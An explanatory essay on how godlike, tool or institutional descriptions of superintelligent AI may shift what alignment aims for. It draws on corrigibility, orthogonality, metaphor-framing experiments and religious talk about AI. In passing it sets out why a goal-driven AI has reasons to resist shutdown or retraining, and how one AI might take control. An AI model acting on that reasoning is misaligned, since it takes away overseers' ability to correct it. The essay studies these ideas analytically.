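# Godlike superintelligence and the goals of AI alignment: how descriptions of AI change what alignment is expected to achieve

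## What alignment is for, and how a description of AI could change it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend or value. The field covers both ordinary chatbots and superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the latter term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Its publisher, Oxford University Press, warns that just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, the fate of humans could come to depend on machines that surpass them in general intelligence.

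Some people describe superintelligent AI as an all-knowing, all-powerful god, either a saviour or a destroyer. Others describe it as a tool that people direct and answer for, or as something closer to an institution, such as a market or a bureaucracy. Critics of the godlike picture think it does harm by encouraging people to hand their judgement over to AI, or to treat alignment as a problem that engineers either solve perfectly or fail at completely. They think the tool and institution pictures favour more modest aims. Testing that criticism requires a list of the aims people might have for alignment and an account of how a description could move someone from one aim to another.

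### The goals on offer

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, quote a warning from the AI researcher Stuart Russell: alignment fails when people give machines objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own". Taken literally, that wording makes every shortfall a failure. The goals that people actually propose vary a good deal in how much they ask:

1. Doing what the user intends. The AI carries out a task as the person meant it, even where the wording was loose.
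2. Avoiding catastrophe. The AI may disappoint in many ways, but it does not cause vast and irreversible harm.
3. Staying correctable. People can stop, retrain or replace the AI, and it does not work against them when they try.
4. Holding good values. The AI does what is right, including where its user gave no instruction or gave a harmful one.
5. Governing well without human direction. The AI makes large decisions for a whole society on its own judgement, and makes them well.

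The order roughly follows how much of the judgement about what is good people hand over to the machine. Technical difficulty may not necessarily increase in the same order. For example, preventing every catastrophe may well be harder than teaching a chatbot decent values.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, goes through a similar progression in smaller steps. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, begins with an AI that follows instructions literally, and recalls King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got it. In a real case, an AI that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An AI that follows the user's intention avoids this problem, but people can intend foolish or cruel things. An AI that follows the preferences people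 reveal through their behaviour would also act on their addictions, their malice, and the low expectations of those who have adapted to hardship. Even if those preferences are corrected for ignorance and bad reasoning, some well-informed people will still want to harm someone. Serving a person's objective interests does not settle what to do when two people's interests conflict. Gabriel therefore ends with values, meaning moral principles that can combine a user's directions with limits on what the AI may do.

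The same paper distinguishes minimalist alignment, which aims to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, from maximalist alignment, which aims to make AI follow the correct or best scheme of values across a whole society or the world. Gabriel thinks minimalism may not be enough in the end, since an AI could be safe and reliable and still fall far short of what people truly want. But because people reasonably disagree about morality, Gabriel sees the central task as finding fair principles they can endorse despite the disagreement, rather than discovering the true morality and building it into AI.

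A maximalist goal need not be a perfectionist one. A perfectionist goal is all-or-nothing, so anything short of full success counts as failure, while a graded goal gives credit for partial success and leaves room to correct errors later. Someone who wants only to prevent human extinction has a minimalist goal, but it is all-or-nothing if they believe that a single mistake would end everything. Someone who hopes that AI systems become steadily wiser about justice, and welcomes each improvement, has a maximalist goal that is graded. Describing AI as godlike could therefore raise the standard for alignment, remove the credit for partial success, or do both.

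### Correction, and who defers to whom

An AI that stays correctable is called corrigible. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines such an AI as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though a rational agent has reasons by default to resist. Almost any goal gives an agent those reasons. If an AI's goal is to sell as many chairs as possible, it will sell no more of them once its owners shut it down or retrain it to sell tables. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist, even without malice or a fear of death.

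*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares shutting down an AI to ending an employee's contract. An employer can still dismiss an incorrigible employee who cannot be reformed, and a corrigible AI is one that will not resist being shut down. Corrigibility is attractive partly because nobody has to settle morality first. Nayebi (2026) calls it a more "universally neutral" target than writing down all of human value, and restates five conditions for it, the first being that the AI willingly shuts down when someone presses the button. The approach suits people who expect to make mistakes and want another attempt. Its weakness is that a corrigible AI can be no better than the people with the authority to correct it.

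Corrigibility is a kind of deference, which means adopting another's judgement in place of one's own. A corrigible AI defers to humans, at least on whether it should go on running unchanged. Critics of the godlike picture worry about humans deferring to AI. Both can happen at once. For example, a hospital may keep full power to switch off a diagnostic system while its doctors follow every answer it gives. But the off switch protects patients only if somebody is prepared to conclude that the system is wrong, so heavy human deference can remove much of corrigibility's value.

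Bostrom's book sorts possible superintelligent systems into four types, and these differ in who defers to whom:

- An oracle answers questions and does nothing else. Its influence depends on how readily people follow the answers.
- A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. Its main requirement is to grasp what the person meant.
- A sovereign acts on its own judgement across the world, without waiting for instructions. Good values matter most here, because nobody is giving orders. One proposal for its aim, coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly that it should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.
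- A tool is software without goals of its own, which people apply to a task as they would a calculator or a route planner.

Bostrom doubted that a tool AI would be as safe as it sounds because, according to SuperSummary's study guide, the software's powerful search for solutions could turn up dangerous ones or develop into unplanned agent-like behaviour.

### How much a metaphor can do

A framing is a description that selects some features of a thing and so suggests how to treat it. The communication scholar Robert Entman wrote that framing essentially involves "selection" and "salience". *The landslide’s conceptualizing economic decline and its framing effect* quotes his definition and includes the example that talk of a war on COVID-19 stresses danger and urgency but leaves out the recovery phase.

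In the best-known test of whether such choices matter, reported in *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same crime figures in both versions. When asked what the city should do, 74% of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The others mostly proposed social reform, such as better schools. Only 15 students identified the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics.

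In a second experiment, the two versions differed by only one word, and the gap was about as large (71% against 54%). In a third, the report contained no metaphor, and people instead gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading it. The gap disappeared, so it seems to have come from comparing crime to a beast or virus rather than from the words' associations alone.

Later evidence for this result is mixed. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the original study had no neutral version of the text and no record of what people thought before reading it. They added a version that simply called crime a "problem", and in two of their four experiments they asked for policy preferences before and after the reading. None of the four showed an effect of metaphor, although the last had more than 1,000 participants.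 In the two experiments that asked beforehand, people favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the null result depended on how one of the five answers, neighbourhood watch programmes, was classified. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people had rated this option at about 59 in the earlier research but at about 37 in 2014. Steen and colleagues had counted it as enforcement. Counting it as reform produced a small effect in their largest experiment. Reclassifying an answer after a null result invites suspicion, even when there are good reasons for it, so a new experiment that left out the disputed option provides stronger evidence. In that experiment, 521 people chose between street patrols and school reform, and 61.0% of those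 who read "beast" chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read "virus".

That gap only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was about a third the size of the 22-point gap between Republicans and Democrats in the same experiment. In 2011, the two psychologists had reported that the metaphor made more difference than party did. The effect is probably real but much smaller than it first looked.

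Research on other metaphors supports the same conclusion. The review *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2024) reports three meta-analyses that found small average effects. In the one on politics, metaphor shifted people by about a tenth of a standard deviation overall, with a larger effect on beliefs than on attitudes. The effect also depends on how firmly people already hold their views. Across several versions of the crime study, the metaphors influenced Democrats and Independents but not Republicans, who tended to have firmer views on crime.

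According to Flusberg and colleagues, metaphors are especially useful for complex, abstract subjects that people have no clear picture of, and they have more effect when they continue through a message and into the choices it offers. Superintelligence is that kind of subject for most of the public, and a whole book can describe it in religious language. Researchers who have argued about alignment for years are more like the Republicans in the crime study, so a word would probably influence them less.

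### Three links between a description and a goal

Even if people who call AI godlike want something different from alignment than people who call it a tool, that difference alone would not show that the word caused it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky describe an older case, the "war on drugs" that Ronald Reagan declared in the 1980s. Longer and harsher sentences came with it, and the American incarceration rate has since more than quadrupled. Perhaps talk of war persuaded people that drug users were an enemy to defeat. Perhaps officials already believed that drugs were a grave threat, and therefore both spoke of war and imposed harsher sentences. Or perhaps they wanted harsher sentences anyway and found that calling it a war helped win support for them.

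All three accounts apply to AI. On the first, the description itself changes the goal. A person who hears that superintelligence will be like a god applies what they know about gods to it, for instance that people can't correct a god or get a second try. They then demand perfect alignment without needing a separate argument for it.

Alternatively, the description and the goal both come from a forecast of what AI will be able to do. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* lists among Bostrom's premises that a superintelligence could take control of any resources on earth, including humans. Anyone who believes this has reason to demand very reliable alignment. They might also use the word "godlike", but the argument is just as strong without it. Gabriel reasons from ability to goal in a similar way. On this account, an AI that a person can direct continuously functions "more as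 a tool" and only needs to understand its instructions. If AI works at superhuman speed, continuous direction may be impossible, and the AI then needs sound moral judgement of its own. Gabriel's use of "tool" follows from a judgement about human control.

People may also use a description of AI to justify a goal they chose for other reasons. Flusberg and colleagues note that rival political groups label and relabel policies to win public support. A company that wants light regulation would have a motive to call its product a tool, and a campaigner who wants emergency powers over AI would have a motive to call it a god.

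These accounts can mix. Flusberg and colleagues regard many framing effects as sensible responses to messages that convey different information. A listener who hears "godlike" may reasonably infer that the speaker expects AI to be enormously powerful, revise their forecast, and change their goal to match. The word then influences the listener much as any testimony does. The complaint that the picture itself distorts judgement holds only if the goal shifts even when the listener's forecast stays the same.

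An experiment could check this by giving every participant the same precise account of what an AI can do and varying only how the AI is described. Participants would then say what they want from alignment, how far they would follow the AI's judgement, and what they now believe it can do. If their goals differ between descriptions but their beliefs about its abilities match, the description affects goals without changing those beliefs. Steen and colleagues added a neutral version and a record of prior opinions to the crime study. Doing the same here would show which description changed people's opinions and what those opinions were beforehand.

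Surveys can reach researchers and developers, whose views may barely change after reading a single paragraph in an experiment. A useful survey asks separately what people forecast, how they describe AI, and what they want alignment to achieve. If people with the same forecast have the same goals for alignment however they describe AI, the forecast explains those goals. If their goals differ with the words they use, the words may be influencing the goals, or a motive that the survey missed may be responsible. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether the words or the goals came first.

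Asking people whether a description swayed them is less useful. Hardly any of the students in the first crime experiment named the metaphor as an influence, and in a follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), it influenced even people who could not remember it. But Flusberg and colleagues describe a study of news reports about an alleged sexual assault in which calling one party the victim swayed only the readers who cited that language as an influence.

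Researchers need dated records to tell whether a description of AI shaped a design or was used to justify it afterward. The description would look like a later justification if a developer had settled on the design before anyone there began to describe AI as a god or a tool, or if the same executive used one description with investors and another with regulators while the design stayed the same. Design documents are good evidence because changing what a system does takes far more work than changing what it is called.

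## What it means to call an AI godlike

Jews, Christians and Muslims traditionally describe God as all-knowing, all-powerful, perfectly good, present everywhere, one and beyond human understanding, and they expect God to bring history to an end. Someone who calls an AI godlike could mean any of these things, or something vaguer. The attributes support different goals for alignment. An all-knowing AI that could only answer questions might be an excellent adviser, but an all-powerful AI that understood right and wrong no better than its builders would be frightening.

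### Literal, analogical and mocking uses

The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told AP (2025), "It really is godlike," but did not say which attribute he meant. He was probably thinking of AI's power rather than its wisdom or kindness, because he also spoke of trying to "wake people up" to the risks of AI so that they would put pressure on politicians.

In a 2023 essay for the *Financial Times*, Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, proposed "God-like AI" as a more honest name for artificial general intelligence, by which he meant a superintelligent computer that learns by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) quotes the warning that it could be "a force beyond our control or understanding". This description includes knowledge, power and incomprehensibility,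 but not goodness. Near the end of the *FT* essay, Hogarth describes losing a sister to a brain tumour and says he understands why people want to believe, then calls those who expect good things from God-like AI "evangelists".

Hinton and Hogarth were both drawing an analogy by saying that AI is or will be like a god in some respects. Literal uses are rarer. The inventor Ray Kurzweil comes close, since he eventually answered "Yes" when AP asked whether AI was his religion. But his view seems to be more about people becoming godlike than about worshipping AI, because he expects them to merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

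Other people use the language to mock. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that people who talk of building "one true AI" seem to think they are "creating God or something". O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, writes of tech "prophets" who present a God-like AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to make it safe. The physicist Max Tegmark told AP that some companies are on a "pseudoreligious" quest for "an alternative God", but he also campaigns against the dangers of powerful AI. A person can therefore mock the ambition to build a godlike AI and still take forecasts of powerful AI seriously. Anyone who counts religious words in writing about AI, as the anthropologist Beth Singler has done with tweets, needs to separate joking uses from sincere expressions of faith.

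### Knowledge and power

The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964) that omnipotence and omniscience are "merely loose ways of asserting very great power and very great knowledge". Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things, wanted to compare machines with religious ideas without getting stuck on puzzles such as whether God can make a stone too heavy for God to lift. Treating the two terms as matters of degree makes it reasonable to ask how much power and knowledge an AI might have.

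An all-knowing god knows every truth, including, on many accounts, what people will do tomorrow. Theorists of superintelligence claim much less. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine could meet that standard and still be ignorant of a great deal. Wiener used the example of chess, which an omniscient player would find as trivial as noughts and crosses because they would know the best move in every position. The learning machines of the 1960s instead scored the available moves by rules of thumb, much as people do. A program can beat every human at chess and still be far from knowing the best move in every position. Outside games, a machine may also lack the evidence it needs, since intelligence alone can't reveal how a coin landed in a locked room.

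Good went on to argue that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* ends the quotation there, as people often do, but Good added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The shortened quotation reads like a promise, but Good's full sentence leaves open the possibility that the machine won't cooperate.

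An all-powerful god can do anything, or at least anything that involves no contradiction. Nobody working on superintelligence thinks a machine could break the laws of physics. Bostrom's premise that it could take control of any resources on earth, including humans, is still an enormous claim, but a comparative one, because the machine needs only more power than whoever tries to stop it. Wiener noticed the same thing about the war in heaven in *Paradise Lost*. A god who has to put down rebel angels with thunderbolts is very strong but not all-powerful, and might have lost. If an AI's power is of this kind, people might be able to defeat it, depending on how far ahead it is.

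### Goodness, and why intelligence does not guarantee it

Some religious thinkers hold that God's goodness follows from God's other attributes. The philosopher Richard Swinburne, for example, argues that a being who knows everything, including what is right, and cannot be swayed by irrational desires will always do right. If something similar were true of machines, an AI would become good just by becoming intelligent enough, and little separate work on alignment would be needed.

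Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where "orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence and goals were the two axes of a graph, a mind could be at almost any point on it.

The argument uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at predicting what will happen and choosing actions that achieve a goal. That skill is as useful for making paperclips, Bostrom's standard example, as for curing disease. If engineers improve the planning of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, it will make more of them. The machine might recognize that people object and plan around their objections.

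Some philosophers reply that moral truths motivate anyone who fully grasps them. On this view, a machine that cared only about paperclips would not fully grasp those truths, so it would not be fully intelligent. This reply has a weakness whether or not moral truths exist.

Some people know that what they are doing is wrong and do it anyway, and a machine could do the same. The machine would be just as dangerous if philosophers refused to call it intelligent.

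The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible and leaves open what is likely. Developers train language models on human writing and then train them further to be helpful, so capable models may often have decent values too. But those values would come from the training, and different training could produce different ones. The thesis therefore implies that someone has to make a superintelligence good, but not that it will be evil.

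The idea of alignment is older than the term. Muehlhauser (2012), in a timeline of early thinking about AI risk, quotes Good's remark from 1959 that "the important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings". Wiener likewise warned that a "goal-seeking mechanism will not necessarily seek our goals" unless people design it to. He illustrated the danger with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a magic talisman for £200. Their son then dies in a factory accident, and his employer sends them £200 in sympathy. Wiener expected learning machines to carry out requests just as literally. The paw is an example, even in folklore, of supernatural power without goodness.

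### Present everywhere, single and beyond understanding

Traditional believers hold that God is wholly present in every place. An AI can be present in a weaker sense, because developers can run many copies of a model at once. But each copy has only the data that reaches it and does not automatically receive what the others have learned. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has spoken of a "magic intelligence in the sky", which suggests something closer to divine presence. Theorists seldom include presence in the definition of superintelligence. It matters mainly because it extends an AI's knowledge and power. For example, an AI connected to every bank can monitor and move more money than an AI connected to one.

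The claim that one AI will end up in charge is the counterpart of monotheism. Bostrom calls a world with a single decision-making agency at the top a "singleton". Muehlhauser finds the idea in Dennis Feltham Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, in which the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers and one of the machines improves itself enough to take control of the planet. Theorists disagree about how likely a single AI is to end up in charge. If an intelligence explosion happened inside one project, that project could far outpace all others. If it spread across many projects that traded with and copied one another, no single AI might ever dominate, and the quarrelling gods of Greek myth would be a better comparison than the God of the Bible. Yudkowsky, who discusses this dispute in a section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), has long thought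 the single-project version more plausible.

When believers call God incomprehensible, they usually mean that no human concept could ever describe God adequately. People who call AI incomprehensible may mean only that nobody can explain how a model works inside, which is largely true already, as the title of The Irish Times' *Not even generative AI's developers fully understand how their models work* (2025) suggests. They may also mean that people can't follow its reasoning or predict what it will do. Unlike the incomprehensibility believers attribute to God, these problems need not be permanent, and people may be able to avoid some of them. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman wants governments to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, so that "we can still understand" it well enough to make good predictions. Altman does not expect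 to need the limit forever, because he thinks people will get smarter.

### The end of history

The word "apocalypse" comes from the Greek for "revelation", and ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses comforted persecuted people with the promise of a new world. The nearest equivalent in AI is the singularity, a point at which technology changes too fast for people to foresee or control. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes a colleague's recollection that the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Vinge suspected that von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

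Altman said in December 2026 that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", but Sanders points out that the event has no agreed threshold or date. The phrase "as we know them" is also fairly modest if read literally, since farming ended human affairs as hunter-gatherers knew them and history continued.

A stronger version holds that the arrival of superintelligence will settle the future permanently, either by killing everyone or by fixing in place whatever goals the first such system has. Many theorists take this possibility seriously. It differs from great power alone because people could not undo the outcome, as they can when they rebuild a city after a flood.

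### The systems of late 2026

In November 2026 Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and confirmed that the steps were valid. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Even so, some people wondered whether superintelligence had begun to arrive, according to Euronews' *AI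 just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026).

Less than three weeks earlier, McQue (2026) had reported for NPR on a much easier test, telling Americans how to vote in the midterm elections (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a study of seven AI services, which by late October covered 151,872 answers on the elections (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). In that month's data, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated a third of the time and ChatGPT a tenth of the time. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's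 safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit says it found comparable results on the web version.

ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of responses to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. One model, Muse Spark, twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

The Claude that Alpöge used may have differed from the one that voters could consult, so the comparison is imperfect, but the contrast still makes sense. A computer can check every step of a proof, and a system can try again when a step fails. A registration deadline is a local fact that somebody has to look up, and it may have changed since the model was trained. An election clerk with ordinary abilities gets it right by having the current calendar. The voting errors rule out omniscience, which hardly anyone had claimed, and show that a system's brilliance in one field is a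 poor guide to its reliability in another.

They are weaker evidence about future systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, judged OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, which fits the uneven pattern. Mowshowitz also warned that anyone who expects AI to master only a fixed list of things is "reasoning from a bad premise". Developers may well fix the voting answers, and Hogarth's definition describes a future system.

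The Riemann proof is a good test of incomprehensibility too. Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. They did not have to take Claude's word for it, because the checking programs would have rejected a bad step whoever wrote it, but no such program exists for advice on how to run a country.

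### A million good experts

Suppose a company runs a million copies of an AI. Each copy is as able as a leading expert in whatever field it works in and thinks fifty times as fast as a person, but none has better judgement about what matters in life than a good human being. In a year, the copies would do about as much work as fifty million experts. Small versions of this already exist. Sanders reports Altman as saying that some start-ups now consist of two or three founders and an enormous fleet of AI agents.

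The million copies probably meet Good's definition together, though none meets it individually. Bostrom distinguishes superintelligence that comes from speed, from numbers and from quality of thought, and the copies have the first two. The computer scientist Alan Kay might see nothing new in the numbers. The Irish Times quoted him as saying, "We already have artificial superhuman intelligence," which he identified as science. Millions of researchers together know and can do things that no single researcher could, but hardly anyone considers them godlike.

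The copies' knowledge would grow very quickly in mathematics and software, where most of the work is thinking. It would grow more slowly in medicine, because faster thinking does not shorten clinical trials. Insilico Medicine's trial of a lung drug created with generative AI, for example, involves 320 patients and 52 weeks. The copies' power could be immense, especially if they all worked towards one goal, and a government might struggle to stop them. They would be no better morally than a decent person, and possibly worse in practice. Copies of one mind tend to share its blind spots, so agreement among a million of them is much less reassuring than agreement among a million different people.

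The copies are therefore close to godlike in power, only partly so in knowledge, and not at all in goodness. An enthusiast could call them a god and a sceptic could call them a very large consultancy, even if both agreed about everything the copies can do. If they then wanted different things from alignment, the forecast could not be the reason.

### Which attributes the arguments need

The argument that people should defer to a godlike AI assumes that the AI is both knowledgeable and good. An AI that wasn't good could use its knowledge to deceive people, and even a well-meaning AI could give bad advice if it knew too little. The AI doesn't need to be all-knowing, because it only has to judge the question at hand better than the person asking. It doesn't need power either, because an AI that can do nothing but answer questions could still deserve to be believed.

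People may also defer without good reason. Wiener described "gadget worshipers", who avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision by handing it to a device that they can't fully understand but "which has a presumed objectivity". The device only has to appear knowledgeable and good for them to defer to it.

The argument that alignment must succeed completely or fail completely requires that the AI be too powerful for people to take back control, an idea that Bostrom develops as a "decisive strategic advantage", and that the harm be irreparable. Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in a self-steering car on its first trial unless it had a handle for taking over before it hit a tree. People can improve a badly designed car as long as the handle works, but if there is no handle and only one trip, the design has to be right beforehand. The argument cannot assume that the AI is good, because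 the worry is that it may not be. The argument is stronger if there is only one such AI, since rivals of similar strength might be able to restrain one that went wrong.

If people can't understand an AI, the case for getting alignment right the first time is stronger, because they can't correct a mistake they can't find. But they also can't tell whether the AI's advice is wise, which weakens the case for deferring to it.

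## Who describes AI in religious terms, and to what effect

Very few people who describe AI in religious terms worship it. The best-known exception is Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving car engineer who founded a church called Way of the Future and told the US tax authorities that it would promote "worship of a Godhead" based on AI. According to Epstein's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Levandowski closed the church in 2021, gave its remaining $172,000 or so to a civil rights fund, and announced in 2023 that he was reviving it with a couple of thousand people.

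Levandowski, who wants people to worship a superintelligent machine, asked *Wired* what else but a god anyone would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. Other futurists imagine a similarly powerful machine but reject the word "god". Some of them discuss the "Sysop", a hypothetical AI that would run the world somewhat as an administrator runs a computer network. *Blessed by the algorithm* (Singler, 2020) quotes an online guide to the idea by Mitchell Howe, who wants the machine to obey people. He wrote that a Sysop would expect no worship and would "serve and take orders from mortals".

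### Books, tweets and forum posts

The religion scholar Robert Geraci wrote the main early study of religious language about AI, *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). In popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he found the plot of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which history breaks off, people exchange their failing bodies for better ones, and a new world begins. In Kurzweil and Moravec's version, people copy their minds into computers. The two think this is possible because they regard a person as a pattern in the brain that a computer could reproduce. Geraci also applied to AI the theologian Rudolf Otto's account of the holy as a mystery that both terrifies and fascinates. He takes no position on whether Kurzweil and Moravec's promises will come true. His close reading is a good way to learn what they believe, but it shows little about how many other people share their beliefs.

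Singler studied more casual speech. She searched Twitter for the phrase "blessed by the algorithm", collected 181 tweets posted between September 2014 and October 2019, and sorted them by hand into seven types. The largest group, 54 tweets, referred to blessing only in general terms. Another 33 were about gig work such as driving for Lyft, 31 about how well the user's own videos or posts had done, and 19 about recommendations on services such as Spotify. Only 15 were solely of the explicitly religious type, which included references to altars and prayer. Seven were complaints, three mentioned science fiction, and the remaining 19 combined two types. Including those that combined the religious type with another, 26 tweets, or about one in seven, had religious content beyond the phrase itself.

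The "algorithm" in these tweets was usually software that ranks videos or assigns rides, which is far from superintelligent. But it affected people's incomes, and they couldn't see how it worked, which Singler suggests is partly why they felt it was choosing them. Users' theories about how to win its favour included money, luck, virtue and prayer. But drivers also discuss online how to game Lyft's system, and those who do have hardly surrendered their judgement to it.

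Singler doesn't claim that the phrase is common or that its use is growing. Much of the interest in it came from one tweet in March 2018, in which Keith Coleman, a vice-president at Twitter, reported hearing a Lyft driver use it. She suggests, more boldly, that jokes and metaphors can help a new religious movement seem legitimate, because people who repeat them gradually create a tradition. She accepts that only a much larger offline study could show what effect these tweets had on how people talk elsewhere.

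Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts and Prayers*, used a larger sample from six Reddit forums on the singularity, futurology, transhumanism, philosophy, AI and Christianity. They searched the forums for phrases on four themes. The phrases for AI as a god included "AI god" and "worship AI". Those for prayer and ritual included "pray to AI", but also "daily prompts" and "I ask AI for life advice". They collected the top-ranked posts and up to ten comments on each, for a total of 2,051 texts.

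They then had a language model extract the "religious or spiritual points" from each text, which produced 7,857 statements, or nearly four per text. To group these, a program repeatedly replaced the two closest in meaning with a summary written by a language model, until none left were similar enough to merge. The result was 29 trees, each with a broad theme at its root and users' statements at the tips of its branches. The researchers labelled the main clusters and compared them with parts of traditional religion, matching the singularity with the end times, for instance, and a prompt with a prayer.

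Some users hoped that AI would bring immortality or an age of plenty, and others feared that it would produce the Antichrist. One joked about staying polite to chatbots so AI would spare them when the revolution came. Cheres and colleagues conclude that a "sect" is rising around AI, and say their religious framing "arose organically" from the discussions.

Their method can't support either claim, because searching for "AI god" selects people who discuss AI gods. To learn how common such people are, a researcher would also have to count the posts about AI that never mention religion, and then repeat the count over several years to learn whether their number is rising. A survey is a better way to find out what share of Americans liken AI to a god. The extraction step adds to the problem, because a model told to find spiritual points will tend to find them. What looks like a ritual, such as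 asking a chatbot for advice every morning, may also be just a habit.

The study is more useful as a catalogue of what people say when they do connect AI with religion, though some of those people are critics. One user warned of a "Cyborg Theocracy", a future in which people treat AI policy documents as scripture.

### Dario Amodei as a test case

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is hard to classify. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", named after a Richard Brautigan poem, describes how powerful AI could help to cure most diseases, reduce poverty and strengthen democracy. Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, argues in The Immanent Frame (August 2026) that Amodei, Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen all announce a new age of intelligence in a prophetic tone, though she finds Amodei the least exuberant. In her reading, he believes that humanity was already moving towards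 peace, prosperity and democracy and that AI will get it there faster.

But Amodei also complains in the essay about AI leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thinks it is dangerous to see practical technological goals in religious terms. In "The Adolescence of Technology", published in January 2026, he makes a similar complaint about people who think about AI's risks in a quasi-religious way.

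A search for "prophet" and "salvation" would flag "Machines of Loving Grace" as religious because of a passage that objects to such language. Van Geuns avoids that mistake by looking at the story an author tells. But a story about a better age to come fits almost any optimistic forecast, including a health ministry's plan to eradicate malaria. And if the reading holds whatever Amodei says about prophets, nothing he says could be evidence against it. Still, a disclaimer is easy to write, and the head of a company that raises billions of dollars has good reasons to sound sober.

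It is more useful to ask how an author supports a prediction and what the author thinks could prevent it. Amodei expects laws and bureaucracy to greatly limit AI at first, and readers can compare that with how long regulators take to approve a drug. His belief that history tends towards democracy is much harder to check and is closer to faith in providence.

Van Geuns thinks the phrase "secular religion" helps scholars notice where people have placed their hopes for the future, and that it should not be an accusation. The philosopher Emile Torres uses it as one, against AI enthusiasts whose lives, Torres says, lacked the meaning that traditional religion provides.

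### The political complaint

O'Sullivan is more interested in who benefits. If the public believes that superintelligence is both deadly and inevitable, he argues, it needs a responsible developer to build it first, and each company can present itself as that developer. The company can then justify raising enormous sums while treating public debate as a luxury. Meanwhile, officials and researchers turn their attention to hypothetical machines and away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers who must keep pace with tracking software and content moderators traumatized by the material they review.

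O'Sullivan applies the complaint to alignment, arguing that calling it the central problem assumes that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical rather than political. He would rather see workers help decide how software manages them, citizens' assemblies rule on facial recognition, and developers demonstrate safety before they release a system. None of these measures depends on whether superintelligence arrives, and each would have some value on its own.

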